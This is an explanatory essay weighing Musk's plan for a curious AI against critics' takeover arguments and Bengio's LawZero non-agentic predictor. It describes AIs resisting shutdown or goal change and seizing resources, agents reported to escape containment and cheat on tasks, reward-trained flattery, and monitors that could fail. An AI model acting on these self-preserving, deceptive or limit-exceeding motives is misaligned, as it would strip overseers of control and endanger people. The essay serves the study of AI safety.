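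Musk's most recent statement of the view comes from an October 2026 podcast with the biographer Walter Isaacson. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of the conversation, reports that he again gave truth and curiosity as the main principles. He also said again that a superintelligence would observe people from a distance, as people observe chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and wouldn't actively rule them. He worried, though, that an AI trained on endless stories about machines destroying humanity might absorb the idea.

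### Musk's doubts

Musk doesn't expect people to be able to correct a curious AI that turns out badly. If there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, he told Patel, it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control it. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026) summarizes a July interview with *The Economist* in which Musk doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years. It also mentions his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe.

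In August, Musk reportedly told employees of the coding company Cursor that AI would inevitably escape human control, so SpaceX's AI division had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thinks this makes no sense, because it shouldn't matter who builds something that nobody can control. But if the AI's goals will decide what happens after people lose control, it seems to matter a great deal who chooses them. Musk would then need to get the goals right the first time, and he doesn't claim that he will. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying.

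Musk has suggested other safeguards. In 2023 he wanted regulators to act as referees, and by July 2026 he was proposing that rival companies review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He has also made the economic argument that an AI that fails to promote conscious life won't be able to afford its computing power (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*). This might be true while people are paying for that computing power, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that has its own money or power stations.

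### Curiosity as compression

Musk never defines "interesting", but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a definition. He describes curiosity as the drive to find regularities that let you compress your data better. For example, a century of daily sunrise times for one town makes a list of about 36,500 entries, but once you work out the rule behind them, you can replace nearly all of the list with a short formula. A curious agent enjoys finding a shorter description like this. It is bored by both pure static, which can't be compressed, and a blank wall, which has nothing to compress.

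Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes this drive the single core objective for a proposed line of AI research. The agent compares two versions of its own predictive model, from just before and just after an update, on the observations that follow:

reward = surprise under the old model − surprise under the new model

The agent measures surprise in bits, as in the lever example, and adds it up over those observations. Suppose the old model gave each of the next ten observations a probability of one quarter, which is 2 bits of surprise, and the new model gives each a probability of one half, which is 1 bit. The total falls from 20 bits to 10, so the agent earns a reward of 10. If the observations are coin flips, both models give each a probability of one half, and the agent earns nothing.

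Like the information gain that Orseau and colleagues used, this measure ignores noise. It also depends on what the agent can learn. Csaky remarks that a person living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. An agent in this program also uses resources to observe, act, compute and store memories, so it has to decide which discoveries are worth those resources.

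Compression progress helps to answer one of thezvi's objections to Musk's argument. thezvi says that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to learn is "nowhere". An agent that only wanted its predictions to be correct would be tempted to make that answer true, and Musk sometimes describes truth-seeking as having just this goal, minimizing the error between what you think is true and what is true. An agent that wants compression progress has no such motive. Once it has a good model of a dead planet, it can make no more progress there, while a living civilization keeps producing patterns that it hasn't yet worked out. This makes "maximally curious" the safer of Musk's two slogans.

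The protection lasts only while the agent's model of people keeps improving, however, and there could be an infinite amount to learn about mathematics but not much more to learn about us. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who guessed that a mind filling the universe would be a knowledge seeker, was confident that its search would never end because knowledge is infinite. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, that humans might grow along with such a mind or "may be left behind".

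Csaky's program treats AI as one part of a larger system of humans and tools, and one of its aims is to make the AI easier for people to steer. It doesn't rely on AI finding people fascinating. Csaky also predicts that a curious agent will use resources to get better senses and more ways to act when these would help it learn. That behavior might be useful in a laboratory robot, but it's less reassuring in an AI that nobody can control.

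### What Grok was trained to do

Grok is the closest thing to a test of whether a company can deliberately give an AI this goal, but it's not a very good one, because xAI has never shown that it trains Grok to be curious. Like other chatbots, Grok learned to predict text, and xAI then put an unusually large amount of computing power into reinforcement learning. Patel describes the usual method, in which a program checks the model's solutions to problems and rewards correct answers, or wrong ones that pass the check. A model trained this way may learn a great deal without becoming curious about anything.

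Outsiders know little about the details. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI considers this information a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The American Bazaar reports that a judge later refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

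The company's published safety policies describe a more conventional plan than Musk does. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it trains its models to be honest and to obey a hierarchy of instructions because this makes them easier to control. To be released, a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. That limit is very loose, given Musk's view that lying could drive an AI insane. The June 2026 version, by xAI (2026), drops the number. It includes "maximally truth-seeking" AI in the company's mission and lists training against deception and flattery among its defenses, but it gives no method for making a model curious. Both documents deal mainly with people misusing the models. For loss of control, they describe ways to prevent it, whereas Musk says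 that people can't keep control and should rely on the AI's goals.

Grok has often behaved badly. In July 2025 it attacked Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok could post it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Grok has also promoted white supremacist conspiracy theories and praised Musk to a suspicious degree, according to Landymore. In January 2026 California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing sexualized images of people, possibly including minors, without their consent. A month later he said the company had deflected responsibility and still allowed some such content, according to MEXC's *California builds AI oversight unit, presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

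The images are evidence of poor safeguards but reveal little about truth-seeking, since an AI could seek the truth and still draw whatever its users asked for. The conspiracy theories and the flattery are more relevant because truth-seeking ought to prevent them, and Grok produced both even though its maker had been calling truth the foundation of the project since 2023.

A defender of Musk could say, probably rightly, that Grok never had the goal of understanding the universe, so its behavior can't show what an AI with that goal would do. But this defense saves the theory by giving up its first premise, at least for now. Three years of announcing the goal and building models for that stated purpose hadn't reliably produced even ordinary honesty. People noticed and stepped in when Grok misbehaved, but Musk doesn't expect them to be able to do that with a superintelligence.

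Thezvi reports that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by calling such teams powerless and saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI. But Musk told Patel that the company was working on "debuggers" that would look inside a model, find where its reasoning went wrong or became deceptive, and trace the fault to a particular stage of training. He praised Anthropic's work on the same problem. Such debuggers might eventually show whether a model has the goal of understanding the universe or has only learned to talk as if it does.

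## The case that a knowledge-seeking AI would harm people

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk's plan the month xAI launched. He felt "deep affection" for it, and he agreed that it seems creepy for a company to program one culture's morality into an AI. But he thought the plan would fail, and would be bad if it succeeded. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies.

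In most of their arguments, the critics assume that the AI is curious and finds people interesting. They deny that its interest would keep people alive for long, or that the survivors would be glad of it.

### What happens to interesting subjects

A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. Alexander suggests it might instead find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and experiment on them.

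The control group is the most plausible of these because it's good method. Someone who wants to know whether loneliness shortens lives can learn more by isolating people at random than by watching people who are already lonely and may differ in other ways. Human scientists care about something besides the answer, so they don't run that experiment. An agent whose only final goal is knowledge would run it unless it could learn more by doing something else.

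Musk could reply with his comparison to a nature reserve. Captivity changes how animals behave, so an AI that wants to know how humanity will develop should watch from a distance. That is a good reason not to interfere if humanity's development is the AI's main question. But the AI could answer many other questions only slowly, or not at all, by watching an undisturbed planet, and it could reserve one continent for watching and use another for experiments. An AI that only watched would also withhold a vaccine during a plague, and it wouldn't provide the "age of plenty" that Musk has said he wants.

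In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued some kind of truth only humans could supply might farm people and breed them for it, as people do with chickens. Chickens are our best source of eggs, and this has been terrible for them. Factory farms keep them in whatever conditions produce eggs most cheaply, and some modern meat birds grow breasts so large that they can't walk.

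A knowledge-seeking AI could also care about people, just as some people who want eggs also care about chickens and press farms to treat them better. Such an AI might behave like a decent doctor who does research. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI with other preferences about humans could treat them well. But then its concern for people, rather than its curiosity, would protect them, and an AI with that concern and no curiosity might be just as safe.

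### When the AI has learned enough

A knowledge-seeking AI could also lose interest in happy people. Alexander mentions that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments like timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI starts out learning 800 units of knowledge a year by observing people, and the yearly amount halves every decade as it comes to understand them. If it used the same land and energy for a particle accelerator, it would learn 100 units a year indefinitely. Observing people would yield 400 units a year after ten years, 200 after twenty and 100 after thirty. After that, the AI would learn more from the accelerator and would switch to it, even though observing people had at first yielded eight times as much knowledge.

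A more patient AI would switch on the same date, because every later year spent on people would teach it less than a year spent on the accelerator. Everything it could ever have learned from people after year 30 adds up to about 1,440 units, which the accelerator supplies in less than 15 years. In general,

years until the switch = 10 × log₂(starting yield from people ÷ yield from the alternative)

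so each doubling of people's head start buys them only one more decade.

| Version of the example | When the AI switches |
|---|---|
| As above | After 30 years |
| People start out 1,000 times as informative | After about 130 years |
| The alternative teaches a billion times less | After about 329 years |
| Learning from people halves every century, not every decade | After 300 years |
| People always yield at least 120 units a year | Never |
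| The alternative's yield also halves every decade | Never |

The exact rate of decline affects only the date. Any yield that dwindles toward zero will eventually fall below a constant one.

For the AI never to switch, then, people might have to remain a source of new knowledge forever. Defenders of the plan think they would, and human culture does keep producing things that nobody predicted. But once the AI understood how people write novels, next year's novels might be unpredictable and still teach it little more than a series of coin flips would. People would have to keep inventing new patterns fast enough that the AI learned more from people than from the alternative.

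The other way an AI might never prefer another use for the resources people use is if everything else in the universe became boring at least as fast as humanity does. An AI might learn all it can from physics about as quickly as it does from people, but that would not be enough, because it would compare humanity with the best remaining use of those resources, whatever that is.

The example also leaves out the AI's uncertainty. The AI can't be sure that people won't become interesting again, and it may not be able to bring them back after destroying them, so it has a reason to wait. This uncertainty could protect people for a long time, but it could also lead the AI to keep only a few thousand of them, or some frozen embryos.

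### Substitutes for living people

Studying living people might not be the best way to learn about people. Alexander wonders whether an AI would dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations. The simulated people could be crude, like the citizens in *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, simulate a trillion other intelligent creatures, and finally take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

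The AI might also prefer to study something else. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It would clearly be a mistake to expect this AI to cherish humans for being symmetrical and making lots of wheels, because the same atoms could make something far more symmetrical than a person. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Schmidhuber made this mistake when he expected an AI that loved simple explanations to love humans for being good at finding them. They think Musk makes it too, and that people miss it because "truth" sounds so much nicer than "symmetry".

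*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important* argues that an AI could build fascinating minds if it wanted them, and could keep a digital record of humanity if it cared about its own history.

The best reply is that a simulation contains only what its builder has already measured or understood. If the AI's theory of people is wrong, the simulated people will be wrong in the same way, so it needs real people to discover the error. Evolution and history also involved a huge number of accidents that nobody could reconstruct from first principles. Finally, a living person needs only about 100 watts, and a simulation detailed enough to replace one might use far more.

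These are good reasons to keep some people for a while, but much weaker reasons to keep eight billion, since the first million would probably answer most of the AI's questions. They also don't favor people over newly designed minds, which could produce surprises of their own.

### Boring things with high scores

Anyone building a curious AI has to specify what counts as interesting. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something that scores extremely well but people would find very boring. For an agent that seeks surprise, the superstimulus is static, as the noisy TV showed. An agent that seeks information gain would ignore static but might spend a century counting pebbles.

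Researchers have run into this in practice. *OMNI* (2023) describes how a program told to maximize novelty may produce many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The damage depends on what kind of errors the measure makes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model:

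M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal, M is the measure that the AI maximizes, and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which enormous errors practically never happen, maximizing M does little harm. But the errors may instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that enormous errors are more common than enormously valuable options. Then the options with the very highest scores mostly owe them to error, and among those options a higher M tends to go with a lower G.

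An AI choosing among a hundred experiments would probably never come across one of these rare errors, but a much more powerful AI searching trillions of options would probably choose one. The same measure of curiosity could therefore work well for years and then fail badly as the AI improved.

*OMNI* proposes to replace the formula with a model that has learned what people find interesting from the huge amount of text they have written. The idea is sensible, but models match people's judgment imperfectly. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared how people and language models judge mathematics problems. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems did not reliably agree best about model-written ones. This matters because a curious AI would spend much of its time on questions that no human had thought of. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*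 (2025) found that models and people ask different kinds of questions, and that the models' questions are most like those of people from Western countries.

A simpler fix would be to ask for an AI that settles for any reasonably interesting project instead of a *maximally* curious one. It would be much less likely to choose the option whose score is most wrong.

### Energy, instruments and no interference

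An AI could have reason to harm people even if its goal looks harmless and has nothing to do with them. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people use energy and materials that it could use for computers. People might also switch it off. So Bostrom thinks it would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate anything that threatened it. It might cooperate with people as long as that helped, but Bostrom writes that its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that it could calculate more digits without them.

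A knowledge seeker could use all the same resources, plus scientific instruments. Calculating pi takes only computers, but learning about the universe might take telescopes, accelerators, and sensors in places where people don't want them. The AI would also have reason to resist interference, since it would learn nothing while switched off and might stop trying to learn if people changed its goal. Limiting its curiosity to one small region wouldn't necessarily help. Bostrom argues that an AI that cared about only one place could still want resources from everywhere else, to compute better plans and build stronger defenses.

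Musk can fairly reply that the pi calculator has no use for people in themselves, whereas a knowledge seeker can learn from them, so instrumental convergence gives it reasons both to take their resources and to keep them alive. Bostrom accepts that people might be able to make promoting human welfare an AI's best way to reach its goal. But he warns against relying on this for safety, because the AI's situation can change. Under Musk's plan, the AI would keep people alive as a means to learning, and only while it had no better means.

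People could also threaten the AI by building a serious rival. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares points out that if people have built one superintelligence, they can build another. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that even a moderately advanced civilization could prevent this danger with less than a trillionth of its resources, leaving humans almost no chance of seriously inconveniencing it.

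### The price of leaving Earth alone

Christiano's reply is part of a broader argument, which Musk also makes, that keeping people alive would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that it would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

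Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI would still need a reason to preserve humans, even if doing so took few of its resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense*, they note that you could easily keep a pile of 41 stones in your house, but you probably don't. Yudkowsky makes the same point with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Bernard Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up about the same share of its energy by leaving Earth its sunlight.

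This is a good answer if the AI is completely indifferent to people, but Musk's AI wouldn't be. Geologists keep a lot of stones, even if you wouldn't keep 41 in your house. Musk's argument is strongest here, because curiosity gives the AI a reason to accept a small sacrifice. Even so, keeping the sacrifice small mostly delays the AI's switch to the alternative. In the invented example, making the alternative a billion times less valuable delayed the switch by about three centuries but didn't prevent it.

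For AI in general, the disagreement is about how likely it is to care about people at all. Christiano observes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more than that on all sorts of things, including treating fictional characters well. He thinks an AI could easily end up with some slight preference about the civilization that built it. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, while a commenter on the essay couldn't go above 15%. If misaligned AIs did take over, Greenblatt roughly guesses that half of all people would die and that the chance of extinction would be 25%.

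A slight motivation might also preserve very little. Greenblatt notes that the AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep them only as software, for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder possibility, in which people survive but are no longer in charge. AIs would let humanity continue much as people might spare a civilization of intelligent octopuses if doing so took few resources and was completely safe.

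### Training in the wrong curiosity

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that xAI could give an AI the intended goal. Alexander doubts that anyone can. Developers reward some behaviors and discourage others, but many different goals could produce the same behavior during training.

Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI uncovers Maya cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. Perhaps its actual goal is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the atoms that interest people. Once it became powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be completely confident that it knew everything about an empty solar system.

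A knowledge-seeking AI might be curious only about things that already exist. It might then stop people from having children, because children would only make the world more complicated. Another AI might have learned to value complexity. It would behave well in training, where it would prefer people to lifeless rock because they are more complicated. But pure static is more complicated still, so the AI might eventually replace people with that.

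*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* explains that an AI with no curiosity could pass the tests just because it had calculated that information tends to be useful.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Our ancestors would have seemed to care about healthy meals, but the same instincts don't reliably make people choose them now that Oreos exist. Yudkowsky and Soares also take the "MechaHitler" episode as evidence that nobody can give an AI an exact goal. Musk had tried changing the instructions Grok sees before each user's message, and complained that the problem lay deeper, in the underlying model.

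Alexander's examples date from 2023 and are deliberately extreme. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can interpret what people mean by "curious" fairly well, so the strangest misunderstandings, such as treating emptying the solar system as curiosity, are less likely. But a model can interpret a word correctly and still have a different goal, and good behavior in tests doesn't establish which goal it has.

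### Whether another goal would be safer

This problem affects every goal, as Alexander acknowledges. Obedience and kindness also have to be trained in. If curiosity is no harder to instill than those, Musk can fairly ask critics to name a better goal.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be maximally curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could order it to stop. If he built the AI to be curious instead, he could never undo that. Companies can also practice on obedient AI now, because it does useful office work. Later they could ask it to help make more powerful systems safe, whereas a curious AI might prefer to study insects. More speculatively, Alexander suspects that narrowly missing the intended goal would be unusually bad with curiosity, because some of the goals closest to the good kind of curiosity involve experimenting on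 people.

Musk would presumably answer that nobody will be able to order a superintelligence around, and that anyone who could would be close to a dictator. Alexander gives him credit for not wanting that role, but points out that Musk is still deciding what the AI's goal should be and won't be able to change it later.

Alexander is also unconvinced by Musk's worry that an AI with programmed morals might turn into its opposite. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and as of 2023 he had never seen it start praising Hitler. He argues that if goals did flip like that, curiosity could flip too, and the AI might sterilize the Earth because it preferred moon dust to living things.

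Alexander has the better argument as long as people can keep an AI obedient. If Musk is right that they eventually can't, the outcome depends on what the AI wants. Curiosity would then be a safer goal than calculating pi or making paperclips, since it gives the AI some reason to keep people alive, but it would be less safe than caring about them. Surviving also wouldn't necessarily be good for people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an AI did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, the result would probably be horrible, so an AI with a little interest in people might be worse for them than one with none.

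### How powerful the AI would have to be

An AI would have to be far more powerful than any that exists to scan everyone on Earth, simulate a civilization, or take the planet apart. It would also need that power to replace people with better minds, at least if it had to overcome their resistance first.

A knowledge-seeking AI would not need to be superintelligent to harm people. If it ran a social network, it could experiment on users by showing half of them something that made them miserable and comparing them with the other half. If people depended on it to run a hospital, it could hurt them by losing interest in the work. Small programs already pursue worthless novelty, and a developer can train the wrong goal into a weak AI as easily as into a strong one.

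Instrumental convergence applies to both very powerful and weaker AIs, but in different ways. A very powerful AI could gather resources on a cosmic scale, so it would lose little by sparing the Earth. A weaker one, still confined to Earth, would lose more by sparing people. Christiano thinks that weak AI systems might kill a lot of people while taking over, because they would have trouble finding another way to ensure that humans weren't a threat. He worries even more about conflict between powerful AIs. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but the same delay could decide a war between two evenly matched AIs, and neither might be willing to slow down to keep the Earth habitable.

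## The case for AI that understands but does not act

Musk and his critics argue about what a curious AI would do to people. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build an AI that would know a great deal about the world and answer questions honestly but wouldn't want anything, including more knowledge. He calls it Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

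The system resembles an idealized theorist more than a working scientist. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what will happen but have no preference about it. They divide agency into intelligence, goals, and "affordances", which are the actions open to a system. A brilliant system that can't act has no effect on the world, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular way. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances, and no goals. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bengio needs the further claim that a highly intelligent system can exist without any final goal.

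Today's language models, by contrast, pick up goals nobody intended, according to Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals such as staying alive. Developers then reward the answers that people like, which teaches the models to choose answers for their effect on people. The result can be as mild as flattery or as serious as the 2026 incidents that Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks.

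### How it would answer a question

LawZero would begin by labeling the training data. If the internet filled with posts claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would instead learn from records such as "this person wrote in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which are true whatever shape the Earth is. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs would count as facts. From more flat-Earth posts, the system would learn more about the people who write them. Users would ask whether the Earth is flat to get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of what someone might say.

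The system then needs theories to explain these records. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a world model that generates theories and a separate part that uses them to answer questions. In LawZero's more recent descriptions, a generator suggests explanations and a "Predictor" estimates how likely they are. The generator can suggest any explanation, however imaginative or even misleading, because only the Predictor has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the Predictor to a court that weighs charges brought by someone else.

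Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it explains the data, with shorter theories favored at the start, much as in Orseau's agents. To answer a question, the system averages over the theories:

probability of the answer = Σ (weight of the theory × probability of the answer on that theory)

Suppose fish are dying in a lake next to a paper mill. One theory is that the mill is killing them, and the other is that algae that grow in warm weather are. Both explain the evidence equally well, so each has a weight of one half. If the mill closed for the summer, the fish would have a 90% chance of recovering under the mill theory and a 20% chance under the algae theory. The system would put the overall chance of recovery at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. If a laboratory then finds a chemical in the fish that is four times as likely under the mill theory as under the algae theory, the weights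 become 0.8 and 0.2, and the chance of recovery rises to 76%. The system can report the theories along with the number, so a user can see that most of the uncertainty is about the cause.

Suppose a company has trained an assistant by rewarding answers that customers like, and the mill's owner asks it the same question. The owner would prefer to hear that closing the mill won't help, so the assistant would get a better rating by talking only about algae and answering 20%, even if it understood lakes as well as Scientist AI does.

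A knowledge-seeking agent would be dangerous in a different way. Before the laboratory result, closing the mill has an expected information gain of about 0.4 bits, so the agent has a reason to get it closed, or to do something worse to the lake if that would settle the question faster. Scientist AI would answer 55% and do nothing to learn more. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit the past equally well, the system "rests in that ambiguity", with no drive to find out which is right.

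### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a system that only makes forecasts can affect the world, because people react to them. Suppose a bank's customers follow the system's forecasts of whether the bank will fail this week. If the system puts the chance below 50%, they stay calm and the real chance is 10%. If it puts the chance at 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would therefore both be accurate once published.

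Training that rewarded accuracy after the event would favor the 99% forecast, because its expected surprise is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for the other forecast. The system would learn to start bank runs just because a doomed bank is easier to predict than a healthy one.

Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor on a different question: if the system published the number *q*, how likely would the bank be to fail? A separate program, the "scaffold", would then look for a value that satisfies

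q = Q(failure | the system publishes q)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. Here it would find both 10% and 99%, and choose between them by a rule that people had written and could inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one. Sometimes no value works, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps everyone at home. The scaffold could then publish the nearest value or nothing.

For this to work, nobody can use the effects of the published forecasts to decide which version of the Predictor to keep. LawZero could add the events to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records, but it couldn't compare several versions in use and keep the most accurate one. This rule is demanding, since most engineers would want to make that comparison. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

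### What LawZero has proved

In their paper, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor "honest" if its answers, which can still be wrong, depend only on its starting assumptions, its data and the theories it can represent, and never on the effects the answers might have.

They call training "consequence-invariant" if it has no preference about the future. To test for this, take all the possible futures and swap them around in any way that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. Training should treat a Predictor and its swapped version alike, so that

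J(Q) = J(σQ)

where J is the training error and σ is the swap.

For example, suppose a counter moves one step left or right along a number line, and whatever chance the Predictor publishes for a step to the right becomes the real chance. A Predictor with the goal of getting the counter to +5 would push it right from both −3 and +3. This Predictor fails the test, because swapping left and right swaps those two points, so the pushes from them should be in opposite directions. But a Predictor with the goal of getting the counter to 0 would pass, because it would push right from −3 and left from +3. The test rules out a goal only if some swap would turn it into a different one, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

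The design also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much. The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of the harm. An answer that raises p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69, and one that raises it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.11. A limit of 0.5 would therefore block the first answer and allow the second, even though the second raises the risk by ten times as many percentage points. Whoever sets the limit should consider carefully whether that makes sense.

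A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount overall, even with the guardrail on. The main theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, Predictors have random settings. If these untrained Predictors are grouped by their training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply the share in a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

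The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues have arguments for this but no proof. They think C is small because training isn't directed toward dangerous Predictors and could favor them only by accident. They think R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger 100 times for each of them. If a Predictor had a 1% chance of making each mistake, independently of the others, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

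The number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example makes R look much smaller than it might be. Mistakes in a neural network tend to have common causes. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand has a blind spot for slow, friendly manipulation. That one fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and R would then be about one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate could fail if harmful errors are of a kind that many networks with similar scores share, which would have to be tested by experiment.

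Another gap is that the guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks could add up. A hundred answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds would multiply the odds by about 8,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that this wouldn't happen with a perfectly honest Predictor, and they suggest keeping a running budget of risk. People also have to specify the harm. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several Predictors.

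A Predictor might also have knowledge that it can't put into words. The problem of getting a model to report what it actually believes is called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that a Predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That would be enough for many purposes, but a guardrail that silently withholds the crucial fact about a poison would offer little protection.

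The paper proposes experiments but reports none. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Researchers could also check whether the system distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", for instance by rewording questions and looking for contradictions.

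### Helping scientists and checking other AIs

Scientist AI could suggest hypotheses to researchers and estimate how likely each is to be true. LawZero also wants it to help researchers build more intelligent AI safely, so they don't have to rely on agents that might have their own goals.

Its other main use would be as a guardrail for those agents. Before an agent ran a command or sent a message, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as the ideal monitor for the most advanced AI systems. An honest monitor would be better than one that might side with the agent, but it would also have to understand what the agent was doing. If it knew much less about computer security than the agent, it could honestly approve a disastrous command. Blocking an action isn't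 always safe either. An agent that runs a hospital's ventilators needs a safe default for when its actions are blocked, and Bengio and colleagues leave such cases for separate analysis.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good enough predictor could turn it into an agent. They could ask it which of a thousand emails would be most likely to bankrupt a rival, send that one, report what happened, and ask again. A short program could do this in a loop. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the Predictor inside it would still have none.

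LawZero accepts this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes much the same loop and calls for technical guardrails, security and laws to prevent it. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar public users from asking how people or other agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. This rule alone would be easy to get around, since a user could usually ask about the chemistry instead, so they would have another copy of the system screen each question for likely harm.

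A commenter on the 2025 paper doubts that the line between agents and non-agents is sharp enough to rely on. A program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it grades highest. The commenter adds that a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply what it learns to its own behavior, and that people could easily build an agent around a predictor by accident.

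Another commenter replied that agency is a matter of degree and that training has a large effect on it. A developer who trained a system on a company's stock price over several years, with the system taking many actions every second, would almost certainly get a powerful agent. Training a system only on whether each answer fits a fixed set of data is much less likely to produce one. This seems right, and it is enough to make LawZero's approach worth trying. It also means that the safety of Scientist AI depends on what people connect it to. The danger may already be present in an ordinary agent's model, but somebody would have to add it to Scientist AI, which gives everyone else a chance to notice and object.

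### Who chooses the experiments

Science needs new data, and Scientist AI wouldn't seek it out. This matters less in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer almost for free. In medicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A system that had read every medical paper would still be uncertain about a drug that nobody had tried.

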